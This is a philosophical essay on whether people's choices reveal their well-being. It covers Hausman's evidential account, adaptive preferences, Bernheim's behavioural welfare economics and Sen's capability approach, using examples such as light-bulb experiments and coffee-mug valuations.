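Some people meet the first two conditions but still act against their own judgement. For example, a smoker may know that quitting would be better but lack the willpower. Hersch treats this as a failure of the third condition, since the smoker's choice does not aim at the smoker's good. An observer who relied on the smoker's stated preference instead of the choice would avoid this problem, but would have to trust what the smoker said.

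Concern for welfare gives a government reason to defer to people's choices only if people are better judges of their own good than officials are. The worker may be a poor judge of how to spend an evening but still a better one than a civil servant who has never met them. An outside evaluator is usually the better judge of the dose of a medicine.

The account's main attraction is that its conditions do not mention pleasure, desire or a list of goods. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could both accept that people who know their options, judge well and seek their own benefit will tend to choose what is good for them. When the conditions fail, the account gives preferences no support. Hausman (2012) accepts this in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* and concludes that there is then little reason to satisfy them.

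### Checking the conditions

If people are good judges of what is good for them and act on their judgement, their choices indicate it. This is hard to deny, but it does not yet justify relying on anyone's choices, because people can be wholly self-interested and still judge badly what is good for them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to use, or are at least the best evidence available.

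We test a thermometer's reliability by comparing it with another measure of temperature. Testing how reliably people's preferences indicate what is good for them would likewise require some other way of knowing what is good for them, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without a theory of well-being. Hausman answers that economists need some idea of what is good for people, but not a theory. They can use platitudes that people with very different theories accept, such as that enjoyment usually makes a life better and illness usually makes it worse.

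Hersch asks why officials would need to study choices if they already know from platitudes what is good for people. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, in which officials use platitudes to find the kinds of situation where people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. For example, no platitude can settle whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, but if parents choose sensibly when buying other clothes, officials could reasonably rely on their choice of uniform.

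We come to trust most instruments and witnesses this way, but the method has a weakness here. Choices that everyone agrees about are likely to be easy, and people who choose well in easy cases may do badly in difficult ones. Nearly everyone avoids drinking bleach, but that is little reason to trust their choice of pension, where the benefits are decades away and the terms are confusing. The inference is safer when the two situations are alike in what makes choosing hard, such as how soon people learn the results and how often they can try again.

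### Evidence that conflicts

Other evidence also meets this standard. People can report how satisfied they are with their lives, and researchers can record their mood from moment to moment or look at their health and life expectancy. Hersch argues that platitudes support these measures in the same way they support choices. Each is reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. For instance, surveys of life satisfaction have obvious faults. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. But people are usually competent to say how their lives are going, so the account gives a government no general reason to prefer choices to surveys.

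This matters because the measures sometimes disagree, and Hersch gives two examples. Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker between countries and over time. Other economists dispute his findings. If he is right, a government that judges by what people buy and earn will value economic growth much more than one that judges by what they say about their lives.

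The other example comes from Daniel Kahneman's work on pain. Patients rated their pain throughout a colonoscopy and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their later judgments had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), and a much higher one with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently. In a similar experiment with unpleasant sounds, most people chose the longer of two noises when it ended gently.

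Hersch concludes that officials cannot use the evidential account to decide which measure to believe in such cases. They would have to adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as cost, or give up trying to promote well-being. This may be too pessimistic in the colonoscopy case. If patients prefer the longer procedure because they misremember how much it hurt, they have a false belief about one of their options, so the first condition rules out their preference. The account would then favour the moment-by-moment record. But some patients might know how much the longer procedure hurt and still want the gentler ending. Whether they would be making a mistake depends on whether only the total amount of pain matters, which platitudes do not settle.

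### Choices that contradict each other

People's choices can also conflict with one another. On average, people value a coffee mug about twice as much once they have been given it. So someone who would choose £5 over the mug before owning it may refuse to sell it for £5 an hour later. They know what a mug is, they want to benefit themselves, and nothing about the mug has changed. Yet their choices indicate both that the mug is worth less than £5 to them and that it is worth more.

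In *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, Heutel (2024) thinks that anomalies like this one cast doubt on the whole approach. Economists often try to remove such effects from people's preferences before using those preferences to measure welfare. Heutel argues that the evidential account does not justify removing the effects, and that it has implausible implications about welfare if they stay in. Heutel thinks the account could be modified to handle them, however. A natural modification is to give some choices less weight than others, as a court does with witnesses. But an observer can't tell which price for the mug deserves less weight without knowing something about what distorts people's judgement, or about how much good a mug does.

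Hausman had by then moved in this direction himself. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he considers employees whose employer enrols them automatically in a pension scheme. Many had no settled preference about pensions beforehand and might have been equally content if left out, so their contentment can't show which arrangement is better for them. He now treats people's own judgement as one piece of evidence, and relies on generalisations about what is good for most people to decide whether a choice is a mistake.

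His main example is Mary, who is close to being diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Hausman doesn't try to decide whether the real Mary is the one who ate the mousse or the one who regretted it. He thinks a café owner who wants to put fruit in a more prominent place needs to know only that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. He calls these claims uncontroversial, but the last is open to dispute because people enjoy mousse, and enjoyment was one of his own examples of something that makes life better. In Mary's case the risk to her health probably outweighs the pleasure. For most people, we could learn from platitudes that health and pleasure both matter, but not how much. Hausman's proposal is still reasonable for moving the fruit, since anyone who wants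 the mousse can still take it.

### Can informed preferences do better?

Another response is that preferences are more than evidence of what is good for people. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences. For a preference to count as informed, the person needs accurate information about their options and reasonably consistent preferences, but need not know everything or be perfectly rational. This standard is less demanding than those of many earlier theorists, and it avoids the objection that someone who knew everything would be too different from the actual person for their wishes to be relevant.

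Richard Kraut argues against theories of this kind that nothing is good for a person simply because they want it, however well informed they are. If learning Italian is good for the worker, this is presumably because of what it is like to know Italian, and it would still be good if the worker no longer wanted to learn it. Fumagalli replies that an informed-preference theorist can accept that knowledge and friendship are good for people in themselves, provided they are ultimately good because people have informed preferences for them. Kraut denies that informed preferences can make them good.

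Fumagalli's positive argument is that people who satisfy informed and consistent preferences tend to do better than people who satisfy confused ones. For example, people who have their facts wrong miss their own goals, and people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by trading in a circle. This is true, but Hausman and McPherson could accept all of it. If informed preferences tend to lead to better results, they are good evidence of well-being, but it does not follow that well-being consists in satisfying them.

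Fumagalli is more persuasive about the limits of the evidential account. Hausman acknowledges that its conditions, taken together, "are often not met". Where they are not met, or nobody can tell whether they are, economists have little basis for inferring what is good for people from their choices. Fumagalli also points out that knowing health and happiness are generally good does not help where theories of well-being disagree. The informed-preference theory gives an answer in more of these cases because it adopts one of the disputed views of well-being, so its answers are only as good as that view.

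### Policies that change what people want

The preferences discussed so far belong to someone whose outlook stays roughly the same, but a large public project can also change people's outlook. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents protested, but once the centre was closed, most approved. An observer who relied on preferences would have judged the plan bad for residents before it happened and good for them afterwards.

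The residents may have expected shops to close and then learned that they stayed open, in which case their later preference was better informed and is better evidence of what is good for them. But people also tend to like whatever arrangement they already have. If the residents would have gone back to favouring cars as soon as the cars returned, neither preference would show which arrangement was better for them.

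When a change is small, an observer can often check a preference against the person's other attitudes. Someone who is training for a marathon and always regrets eating cake probably benefits more from fruit, and moving the cake to another shelf will not affect their wish to run. But a large change, such as removing cars from a city, may alter the attitudes the observer would have used to decide between the two preferences, including how much people enjoy being outdoors, how they feel about a slow journey to work and what they expect of their neighbours.

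When someone's preference changes and an observer has no reason to reject either the old one or the new one, the observer can treat the two as the ends of a range. Suppose that an energy-saving appliance has an even chance of gaining its owner €1,500 or losing them €1,000. A buyer who counts losses double will value it at −€250 (half of €1,500 minus half of €2,000). If the appliance becomes standard and the same buyer starts to count gains and losses equally, its value to them rises to €250. The buyer's preferences then leave open whether a law requiring such appliances would be good for them. On the evidential account, other evidence can help to decide, such as a trial that measures how buyers fare. The range can still rule out more extreme answers, but only if neither end comes from people getting used to something bad.

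### Satisfaction with little

Philosophers call it "adaptive preference" when deprived people come to want less, as Sen described. Jon Elster took the idea from Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen's examples are a cheerful beggar, a landless labourer and a housewife under her husband's control, all of whom might judge that their lives are going well. Sen also cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows in India were generally worse off than widowers at that time, but only about one in forty widows in the survey described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half the widowers. The survey recorded what people said, not what they chose, but someone who doesn't think she is ill is also unlikely to go to a doctor.

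In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not complain until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with what it could be, and then they began to demand improvements. Nussbaum concludes that a government should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be rather than by how satisfied they are. She proposes doing this with a list of central capabilities that includes health, education and control over one's surroundings. On the evidential account, the women did not meet the condition of competence, or perhaps did not know what options they could have had.

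Serene Khader warns against drawing this conclusion too quickly. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that deprived people often see their situation clearly and are making the best of it. A woman who eats less than her husband and sons may believe that she deserves less. Or she may be hungry and resent it, but have worked out that the family will lose its income if her husband is too weak to work. An observer would see the same choice either way. In the second case, her choice is good evidence that eating less is her best option, but not that she is doing well. A choice is evidence only of how the available options compare, and all of them may be bad.

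Adapting to circumstances is not always a mistake, either. A runner who loses the use of her legs and becomes devoted to the cello has changed her preferences to fit what she can do, and her new life may be as good as the old one. Khader therefore counts only some preferences formed under constraint as adaptive: those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up after thinking them over and experiencing better conditions.

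The last part of the definition suggests a test. If the woman starts to eat as much as her husband once there is enough food for everyone, she was probably never content with less. If she keeps eating less, she may have come to believe that she deserves less, and Khader would want people to discuss it with her before deciding that they know better. But new conditions can also produce new adaptations, as may have happened in Ljubljana, so a change of preference alone doesn't show that the earlier one was the mistake. Khader relies on a conception of basic flourishing to tell the difference, which has to come from somewhere other than the woman's choices.

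## Can mistaken choices be filtered out without a theory of the good?

Khader relies on a conception of flourishing to decide which of a person's preferences to discount. Many economists would rather not adopt one. They study choices that look like mistakes, such as leaving a pension contribution at the rate the employer set by default, and want to correct them by the standards of the people who make them. In 2016, B. Douglas Bernheim set out one of the fullest proposals in this field, which is called behavioural welfare economics. He proposed discarding the choices that rest on a misunderstanding and measuring welfare by the rest.

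### Boxes and fruit

Bernheim thinks standard welfare economics relies on three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being; our judgments follow coherent, stable preferences; and those preferences guide our choices, because we choose in order to benefit ourselves. If these premises hold, economists can tell whether someone is better off with a salad than with a sandwich just by knowing which they would choose.

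Bernheim defends the first premise by arguing that a person's life is their own and that nobody else can feel what they feel. Experiments in which people choose badly seem to count against this premise, so he distinguishes direct judgments, about what someone wants for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about what will bring it about. Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box. She is wrong in her indirect judgment about the boxes but not in her direct judgment about fruit.

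If what Norma ultimately wants is a feeling, such as satisfaction, then fruit is also a means to an end, and she could misjudge a box even when she can see the fruit inside. Bernheim thinks this matters little as long as she has eaten enough apples and pears to know what they are like. It would matter more for a worker deciding whether to take an evening class for the first time.

Bernheim says behavioural economists have found many faulty indirect judgments but no faulty direct ones. Someone who complains that Norma likes apples too much merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life and has no objective basis for overruling her. A critic could reply that nearly all the choices we observe are indirect, so if people reasoned badly everywhere, economists would have nothing left to defer to. Bernheim answers that the research has found problems only in limited areas.

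Bernheim gives up the second premise because he doubts that people have a complete ranking of their options. Someone might be worried about money, pleased with their work and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well they are doing. They weigh these things up only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what has caught their attention. Two conflicting choices could therefore both be sound. Bernheim's revised premises are that people are the best judges of their own well-being in their direct judgments and their correctly informed indirect ones, and that they choose what they judge will best promote it.

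### What makes a choice a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer the true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim points out that this is circular. An economist who suspected that people want to save more could discard every choice to save little as a mistake, and the remaining choices would then confirm the suspicion.

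Bernheim's own definition of a mistaken choice has two conditions, neither of which mentions preferences. First, the person's understanding of the options and their outcomes conflicts with the information available to them, which he calls "characterization failure". Second, the person would have chosen something else without that failure. American visitors to London sometimes look left, see no traffic and step in front of a bus coming from the right. Their choice meets both conditions, since they misunderstand what will happen and would wait if they saw the bus. Norma's choice meets only the first if she happens to like pears more than apples, because she would then have picked the same box without the failure.

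Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says only that apples would have made her happier, she may have changed her mind. If she says that she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified the mistake behind her choice.

Researchers can also ask factual questions before the choice. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70 per cent of her recent science tests, but she passed 90 per cent. Once reminded, she will pay up to $80. If she has made no other factual error, only the second price counts, so she would lose $10 by turning the security down at $70. An economist can calculate this loss without knowing her real chance of passing, or whether money would be more useful to her if she passed or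 if she failed.

Bernheim applies this standard strictly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the price on the shelf included sales tax than when the shop added the tax at the till. They treated purchases made without the tax on display as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their survey showed shoppers knew about the tax. People may spend less when they have to think about giving money to the government, in which case neither purchase is based on a misunderstanding. On his view, a change in behaviour is a reason to look for a mistake, but not proof of one.

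### Choices before and after information

Researchers have used a version of this approach to study light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and last much longer, yet in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28 per cent of the household sockets that could take them. Several governments banned incandescents, partly on the grounds that buyers overlooked the running costs. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) ran two randomised experiments to see what buyers would choose if they knew these costs, and reported them in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*. The experiments had 2,620 participants, according to J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox*.

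In the first experiment, which took place online, each person had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Both packages normally sold for about $4. People made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information and then made 15 more. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, was carried out, so people had a reason to take them all seriously. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, and had to type in the difference. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

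When the two packages cost the same, about 77 per cent of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb over the incandescent by an average of $2.30. This is much less than the $40 saving, but fluorescent bulbs also take time to warm up and contain mercury, and many people dislike them. Some participants would still pay substantially more for incandescents after learning what they cost to run. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a subsidy of about $3 would make buyers better off, but that a ban would do more harm than good if its only purpose was to correct ignorance and inattention.

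Allcott and Taubinsky let the informed buyers decide how much a pleasant light is worth. But they had to assume that the information told everyone what they needed to know and affected their choices in no other way. They call this perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. About 11 per cent of the treatment group never typed the right answer, even after being told it. In the second experiment, in a home-improvement store, information had no statistically significant effect, and they could rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. Perhaps the shoppers already knew enough, or perhaps they were too distracted to take the information in. Their purchases are good evidence of informed choice only in the first case.

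Financial education raises the same difficulty, since a course may change what people do without improving their understanding. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, measured understanding by asking people to value the same asset under two descriptions. In an example from Bernheim, one description is $10 invested for 15 days at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily, and the other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same to the nearest dollar, but someone who forgot about compounding would expect the investment to pay only $19. Suppose this person would pay up to $15 for the promise and $12 for the investment. If the investment cost $14, they would turn down something worth $15 to them. The $3 gap between the two valuations is the most they could lose in this way, and a good course should reduce it.

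Ambuehl and colleagues tested two versions of a course on compound interest, based on a popular book about investing. Both raised people's test scores and their valuations of the investments, which seemed to correct a common tendency to underestimate compounding. But only the version with practice questions and individual feedback reduced the average gap. Without practice, people raised their valuations indiscriminately, even if they had already valued the investments too highly. The researchers then split the version without practice into its rhetoric and its substance. The rhetoric alone, such as a remark about compound interest attributed to Einstein, changed people's valuations but had almost no effect on their test scores. The substance alone raised their scores but had little effect on their valuations.

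An economist therefore cannot treat a choice as informed just because the person has received the information, or even because they can repeat it in a test. The two descriptions are a better check, as long as people understand the simpler one. People may also discount the future too heavily, but this should not change which course they value more, because it would reduce both valuations in roughly the same proportion.

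### Ranking options when choices conflict

After an economist discards the mistakes, the remaining choices may still conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to rank options without resolving these conflicts. They call a feature of a choice, such as its wording or timing, an "ancillary condition" if it may affect what a person chooses but a planner choosing for them would ignore it. They rank x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available in any of the remaining choices, whatever the ancillary condition.

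Suppose Norma never takes another fruit when she could have an apple, and never takes an orange when she could have anything else. Her choice between pears and bananas depends on how they are presented. The method then ranks apples first and oranges last, but does not rank pears against bananas. Replacing her orange with a pear makes her better off, but the ranking leaves open whether replacing the pear with a banana would.

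The ranking cannot run in a circle. If apples ranked above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples, Norma could not choose anything from a bowl of all three, because each fruit would rank below another that was available. This argument assumes that the first step leaves at least one choice from every finite set of options. However, apples can rank above pears and pears above bananas without apples ranking above bananas, since Norma might sometimes take a banana over an apple when there are no pears.

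Bernheim states a theorem that P* is the only ranking that meets three requirements:

- It contains no circles.
- It ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available.
- It never implies that the person could have improved on a choice that survived the first step.

The second requirement puts every pair in P* into the ranking. The third keeps every other pair out, because if the person once chose y with x available, ranking x above y would mean this choice was a mistake. An economist who wants a more complete ranking has to go back to the first step and find evidence that some choices rest on a misunderstanding.

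The same method gives a range of values in money. Suppose the least that someone would accept for an object is either $3 or $5, depending on how the question is asked, and neither answer comes from a misunderstanding. Owning the object is then worth between $3 and $5 to them. They gain if a programme can supply it for $2 and lose if it costs them $6, but the method can't show whether they gain or lose at $4.

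Bernheim's approach can also be applied to the coffee mugs discussed earlier. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which the median student valued a mug at $7.12 when selling it but at $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money. If one person gave both answers, Bernheim would place the mug's value to them between $3.12 and $7.12, and would narrow that range only if one answer turned out to rest on a misunderstanding. This avoids an arbitrary decision about which price is right, but it may be little help to a government that has to act.

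Wide disagreement about how to interpret people's choices sometimes has little effect on policy. American workers often stay at the default contribution rate in their pension plan, as if changing it were a heavy burden. Economists disagree about whether to count that apparent burden in full. Bernheim and his colleagues found that this made surprisingly little difference to which default was best, because only workers who leave the default bear the burden, and on average it seems lightest for them.

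### The search for true preferences

Other economists try to remove the conflicts altogether. They model how biases distort people's choices, then use the model to infer the underlying preferences from those choices. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this "preference purification". In one version, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to questions about medical risks. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker would fit a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives too much weight to losses. They would then set both biases to zero and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

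Bernheim accepts that this method can work when economists understand how people make the choices, but thinks economists seldom do. Even a model that predicts every choice may be open to more than one interpretation. Suppose people consider only the options that score high enough on one scale, and then take the one that scores highest on another. The first scale might measure how good an option is and the second how noticeable it is, so that people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Or the first might measure how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is, so that people take the best of the options they notice. Both interpretations predict the same choices but lead to different conclusions about welfare, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

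Economists often choose between such interpretations based on their own view of a sensible life. When people plan to save and then spend, many economists treat the plan as the true preference and the spending as a lapse. Bernheim replies that people might be happiest living in the moment and might think too much when they plan. He wonders whether economists favour the plan because they have done well by working too hard and think others should live the same way. He makes an exception for drug addiction, because there is biological evidence that addictive substances disrupt how the brain learns to predict rewards.

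Infante and colleagues make a more basic objection, that there may be no true preference to recover. In their example, a cafeteria customer named Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Supporters of purification would ask what Joe would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this person SuperReasoner, and suppose that he otherwise has Joe's feelings. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But knowing this does not settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning does not settle it either, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does.

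According to Infante and colleagues, purification assumes that everyone contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Economists have not explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be complete. Infante and colleagues allow that some true preferences are obvious. People who pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing would presumably rather pay less, but there is no similar objective ranking of cake and fruit.

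They extend the criticism to Bernheim and Rangel, who also discard choices that people made with impaired reasoning and then rank only the options that context does not affect. Replying in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees that the criticism defeats methods that assign everyone a complete set of true preferences. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. For example, a person might have no wish to read if they already knew everything, but that is no reason to take away their books now.

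Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method escapes this problem if we begin with people's desires about the features of their options. Joe wants his food to be healthy, tasty and cheap, and he combines these desires when he chooses, but they may be too vague to settle which snack satisfies them best. If he takes cake on one day and fruit on another without misunderstanding either, each choice may be a reasonable way of combining his desires, and the gap in the ranking reflects this. SuperReasoner might arbitrarily pick one snack and stick to it for consistency, but this would not show that the snack was better for Joe.

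This is a good defence of the way they rank options. To discard a mistake, an economist only needs to know whether Joe would choose differently if he understood a particular fact, and can sometimes find out by telling him. This does not require Joe to have a complete set of hidden preferences. But the cafeteria's owner cannot use this method to decide where to put the fruit, a question Hausman was willing to answer by appealing to the value of health.

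### Well-being that choices do not reveal

Even perfectly consistent choices made without any misunderstanding may not reveal what makes someone better off. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices alone cannot identify people's objectives, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) sets out and extends their argument. Suppose a man can keep a cash prize or share it equally with a partner, and he shares it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be better off if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would have the money without the guilt. We cannot find out by letting him delegate the decision to someone who will give him everything, because he would feel guilty about choosing that too.

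Bernheim expresses the problem in a formula. Let f(x) be the benefit of having option x, apart from guilt, and g(x) a measure of how virtuous the option is. If α is the strength of the man's guilt, his well-being when he chooses x is

u = f(x) − α[max g − g(x)],

where max g is the virtue of the best option he could have chosen. If α is large enough, he always chooses the most virtuous option. The term in brackets is then zero, so his well-being is simply f(x). His choices depend entirely on g, while the well-being he ends up with depends entirely on f. An observer could watch him for years and learn nothing about f.

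Economists can avoid this result by assuming that people care only about what they get and not about how they come to get it. Bernheim recommended this assumption in 2016 as the least problematic way to make choices useful to a planner. It is reasonable for someone choosing between a red car and a green one, but not for the man with the prize, and we cannot learn from his choices whether it is true of him. Bernheim and Rangel had earlier defined welfare in terms of choice, without reference to any underlying objective. This removes the problem of identification, but it means a higher ranking does not by itself show that someone's life goes better.

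### Informed choice and a person's good

Bernheim's method still requires some assumptions about what matters in a life. He accepts that an economist has to decide which aspects of experience contribute to a person's well-being. For example, someone might care only about what they eat for lunch, or also about having ordered it. He suggests settling this partly by asking people. The economist can then use each person's own view of the good instead of a single theory, but has to assume that this view is correct.

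In the earlier example of a worker choosing between paid overtime and a free class, the method discards the choice of overtime if the worker made it only because they misread the rate of pay. But if the worker understands the pay, knows what the class is like and where it could lead, and still takes the overtime every time, the method ranks the overtime above the class. The class could still be better for the worker on an objective list theory, but no missing fact explains the choice, so the method gives no reason to discard it. The method would also keep the choice of a worker who took the overtime to pay a sister's rent, although that worker was not trying to benefit themselves. The evidential account would exclude that choice, and would count the informed worker's choice only if that worker was a competent judge of what is good for them.

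Bernheim's main defence is that economists have never shown a direct judgment to be wrong. But his method could not reveal such an error, because it treats every choice made with full understanding as correct. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that people's direct judgments are always right. His other argument, that Norma's life is her own, supports letting her decide more than it supports believing that she will decide well.

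Thoma keeps these two claims apart. A government might defer to people's own aims out of respect for their autonomy, while accepting that they can be wrong about what is good for them. On that view, "welfare" in economics need not mean what philosophers mean by well-being, and economists can use Bernheim and Rangel's ranking without assuming that direct judgments are never wrong. But Thoma adds that if respect for people requires a government to defer to them when they are wrong about what is good for them, it is not clear why the government may overrule them when they are only wrong about how to get what they want.

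## What must be known about how the things people choose contribute to a good life?

Bernheim's method lets the worker decide what an evening of overtime or an evening class is worth. An observer who wants to judge this independently has to know what each would do for that worker, such as how much safer the extra pay would make them and how much they would learn. A complete list of the things that make a life go well would not include these facts. Sparks and Wright (2023) write in *Human-centered AI* that a machine can learn people's preferences from their choices alone, but that to learn what is good for them it also needs "all the relevant facts about how the objects of our choices might contribute" to good ends. This understates what it takes to infer preferences, which also requires assumptions about beliefs and errors, but those assumptions don't supply the facts that Sparks and Wright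 have in mind.

### From commodities to functionings

Amartya Sen gave an influential account of how commodities contribute to people's lives in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). He proposed looking at people's functionings, meaning what they manage to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community, rather than at what they can buy or how far they satisfy their preferences. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, illustrate the difference with a bicycle. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one has a disability, hers may not take her as far. To say what someone can do with a bicycle, we need to know a good deal more about them than that they own it.

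In Sen's scheme, commodities have characteristics, and people turn those characteristics into functionings. In symbols,

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is a list of the commodities that person i has, such as two loaves and a bicycle. The function c converts it into a list of characteristics, such as the calories in the loaves. The function fᵢ describes how person i uses those characteristics, and bᵢ is the resulting list of functionings. A loaf contains the same calories whoever eats it, so c is the same for everyone, but fᵢ differs between people. If a clerk who needs 2,000 calories a day and a builder who needs 2,900 each eat 2,300, only the clerk is well nourished.

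People also have some choice about how to use what they have. Sen writes Fᵢ for the set of uses open to person i, and Xᵢ for the set of commodity bundles within that person's reach. The person's capability is the set of all the lists of functionings they could achieve:

Qᵢ = {fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ is in Fᵢ and xᵢ is in Xᵢ}.

A shop's records show part of xᵢ, and a nutritionist can supply c for food, but neither reveals fᵢ. Someone who knew bᵢ would still need one more function to judge well-being. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes Sen's proposal for a "valuation function" vᵢ, which turns the list of functionings into a single number.

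The conditions that affect fᵢ are called conversion factors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental ones. A fast metabolism is a personal factor. Social custom is a sociopolitical one. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a European labourer of his own day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The shirt therefore contributed more to the labourer's social life than it would have to a Roman's. The people someone lives with can also matter. Basu and López-Calva describe a model in which people who cannot read still get some of the benefits of literacy if another member of their household can read.

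National statistics also show that means are an unreliable guide to what people achieve. In 1984, South Africa had an income of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years (Sen, 1988, *The Concept of Development*). South Africa's unequal distribution of income explains some of this contrast, so it does not prove that South Africans got less out of the same money. But public services such as health care and schools also affect what people can do with their own income.

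In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark surveyed ordinary South Africans about what makes a good life and found the distinctions between commodities, functionings and utility less robust than Sen implies. Basu and López-Calva mention a case that supports this. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski reported that the Trobriand Islanders valued possessing and displaying food in itself, and that "man with no food" was one of their worst insults. For them, having a full store of yams was already a kind of achievement, whether or not anybody ate the yams.

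A contribution function extends Sen's idea from commodities to any option, such as an evening class. It describes how much an option adds to each good for a given person in given circumstances. To specify one, an observer must decide which functionings count as goods, which Sen's scheme leaves open. Sen thought studies of poverty could accomplish a lot with a few important ones, such as being well nourished and avoiding an early death. These are less useful for assessing the choices of a worker who will be healthy and well fed whichever option they choose.

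### Causing a good and being part of one

Medicine contributes to health by causing it, while talking with a friend contributes to friendship by being part of it. Philosophers call the first kind of contribution causal and the second constitutive. One way to tell them apart is to imagine getting the result by other means. If a patient could recover just as well without the medicine, skipping it would be no loss. But if two people never talked or spent time together, and a drug gave them the warm feelings that friends have, most of the friendship would be missing.

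Sparks and Wright use this distinction to interpret Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Sparks and Wright think he meant that we deliberate to work out which actions would constitute an end. Some readers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, instead take him to mean that we cannot reason about which ends to pursue. Aristotle compares deliberation to geometry. When someone constructs a square inside a circle, every step has to be a legitimate part of a construction, so it isn't enough that the method leaves a square on the page. Similarly, an orator who wins over an audience by lying has not found a means to good persuasion, because lying is not part of persuading well.

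On this reading, people often know only roughly what they want. They may want fulfilling relationships and success at work without being sure what would count as either. Someone who wants to be a good friend to a grieving colleague has to decide whether that means visiting or leaving them alone. Sparks and Wright also imagine Ebenezer, who neglects everything else to earn money. They think the goal worth pursuing is wealth in Aristotle's sense, which is the right amount of money, handled well and compatible with the other parts of a good life. More money may cause Ebenezer to own more things, but beyond some point it is no longer part of being wealthy in this sense.

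The two kinds of contribution need different evidence. A researcher can test whether a medicine works by giving it to a random half of a group of patients and comparing their health with that of the others, using a measure of health that does not depend on who took the medicine. No similar trial could show that confiding in someone is part of friendship, because any measure of friendship would already have to count confiding or leave it out. Knowing whether it is part of friendship takes an understanding of what friendship is, which people get from experience and reflection. The facts of each case still matter, since a conversation with someone who is only pretending to be a friend contributes nothing to a friendship.

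Sparks and Wright think some people have better access to this kind of evidence than others. A compassionate person notices that someone is grieving and knows how to comfort them, while a callous one may miss it. This is believable, but an observer needs some understanding of compassion to identify compassionate people, much as Mill needed a way to tell who had lost the capacity for higher pleasures.

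Which contributions are constitutive also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say that conversation is good for us only because it causes pleasure, and so would treat it like the medicine. On an objective list theory that includes friendship and knowledge, the evening class contributes constitutively, because talking to classmates is part of having company and understanding the subject is part of having knowledge. If the class also leads to a qualification and then a better job, it contributes causally to the worker's security, as the overtime does through the pay.

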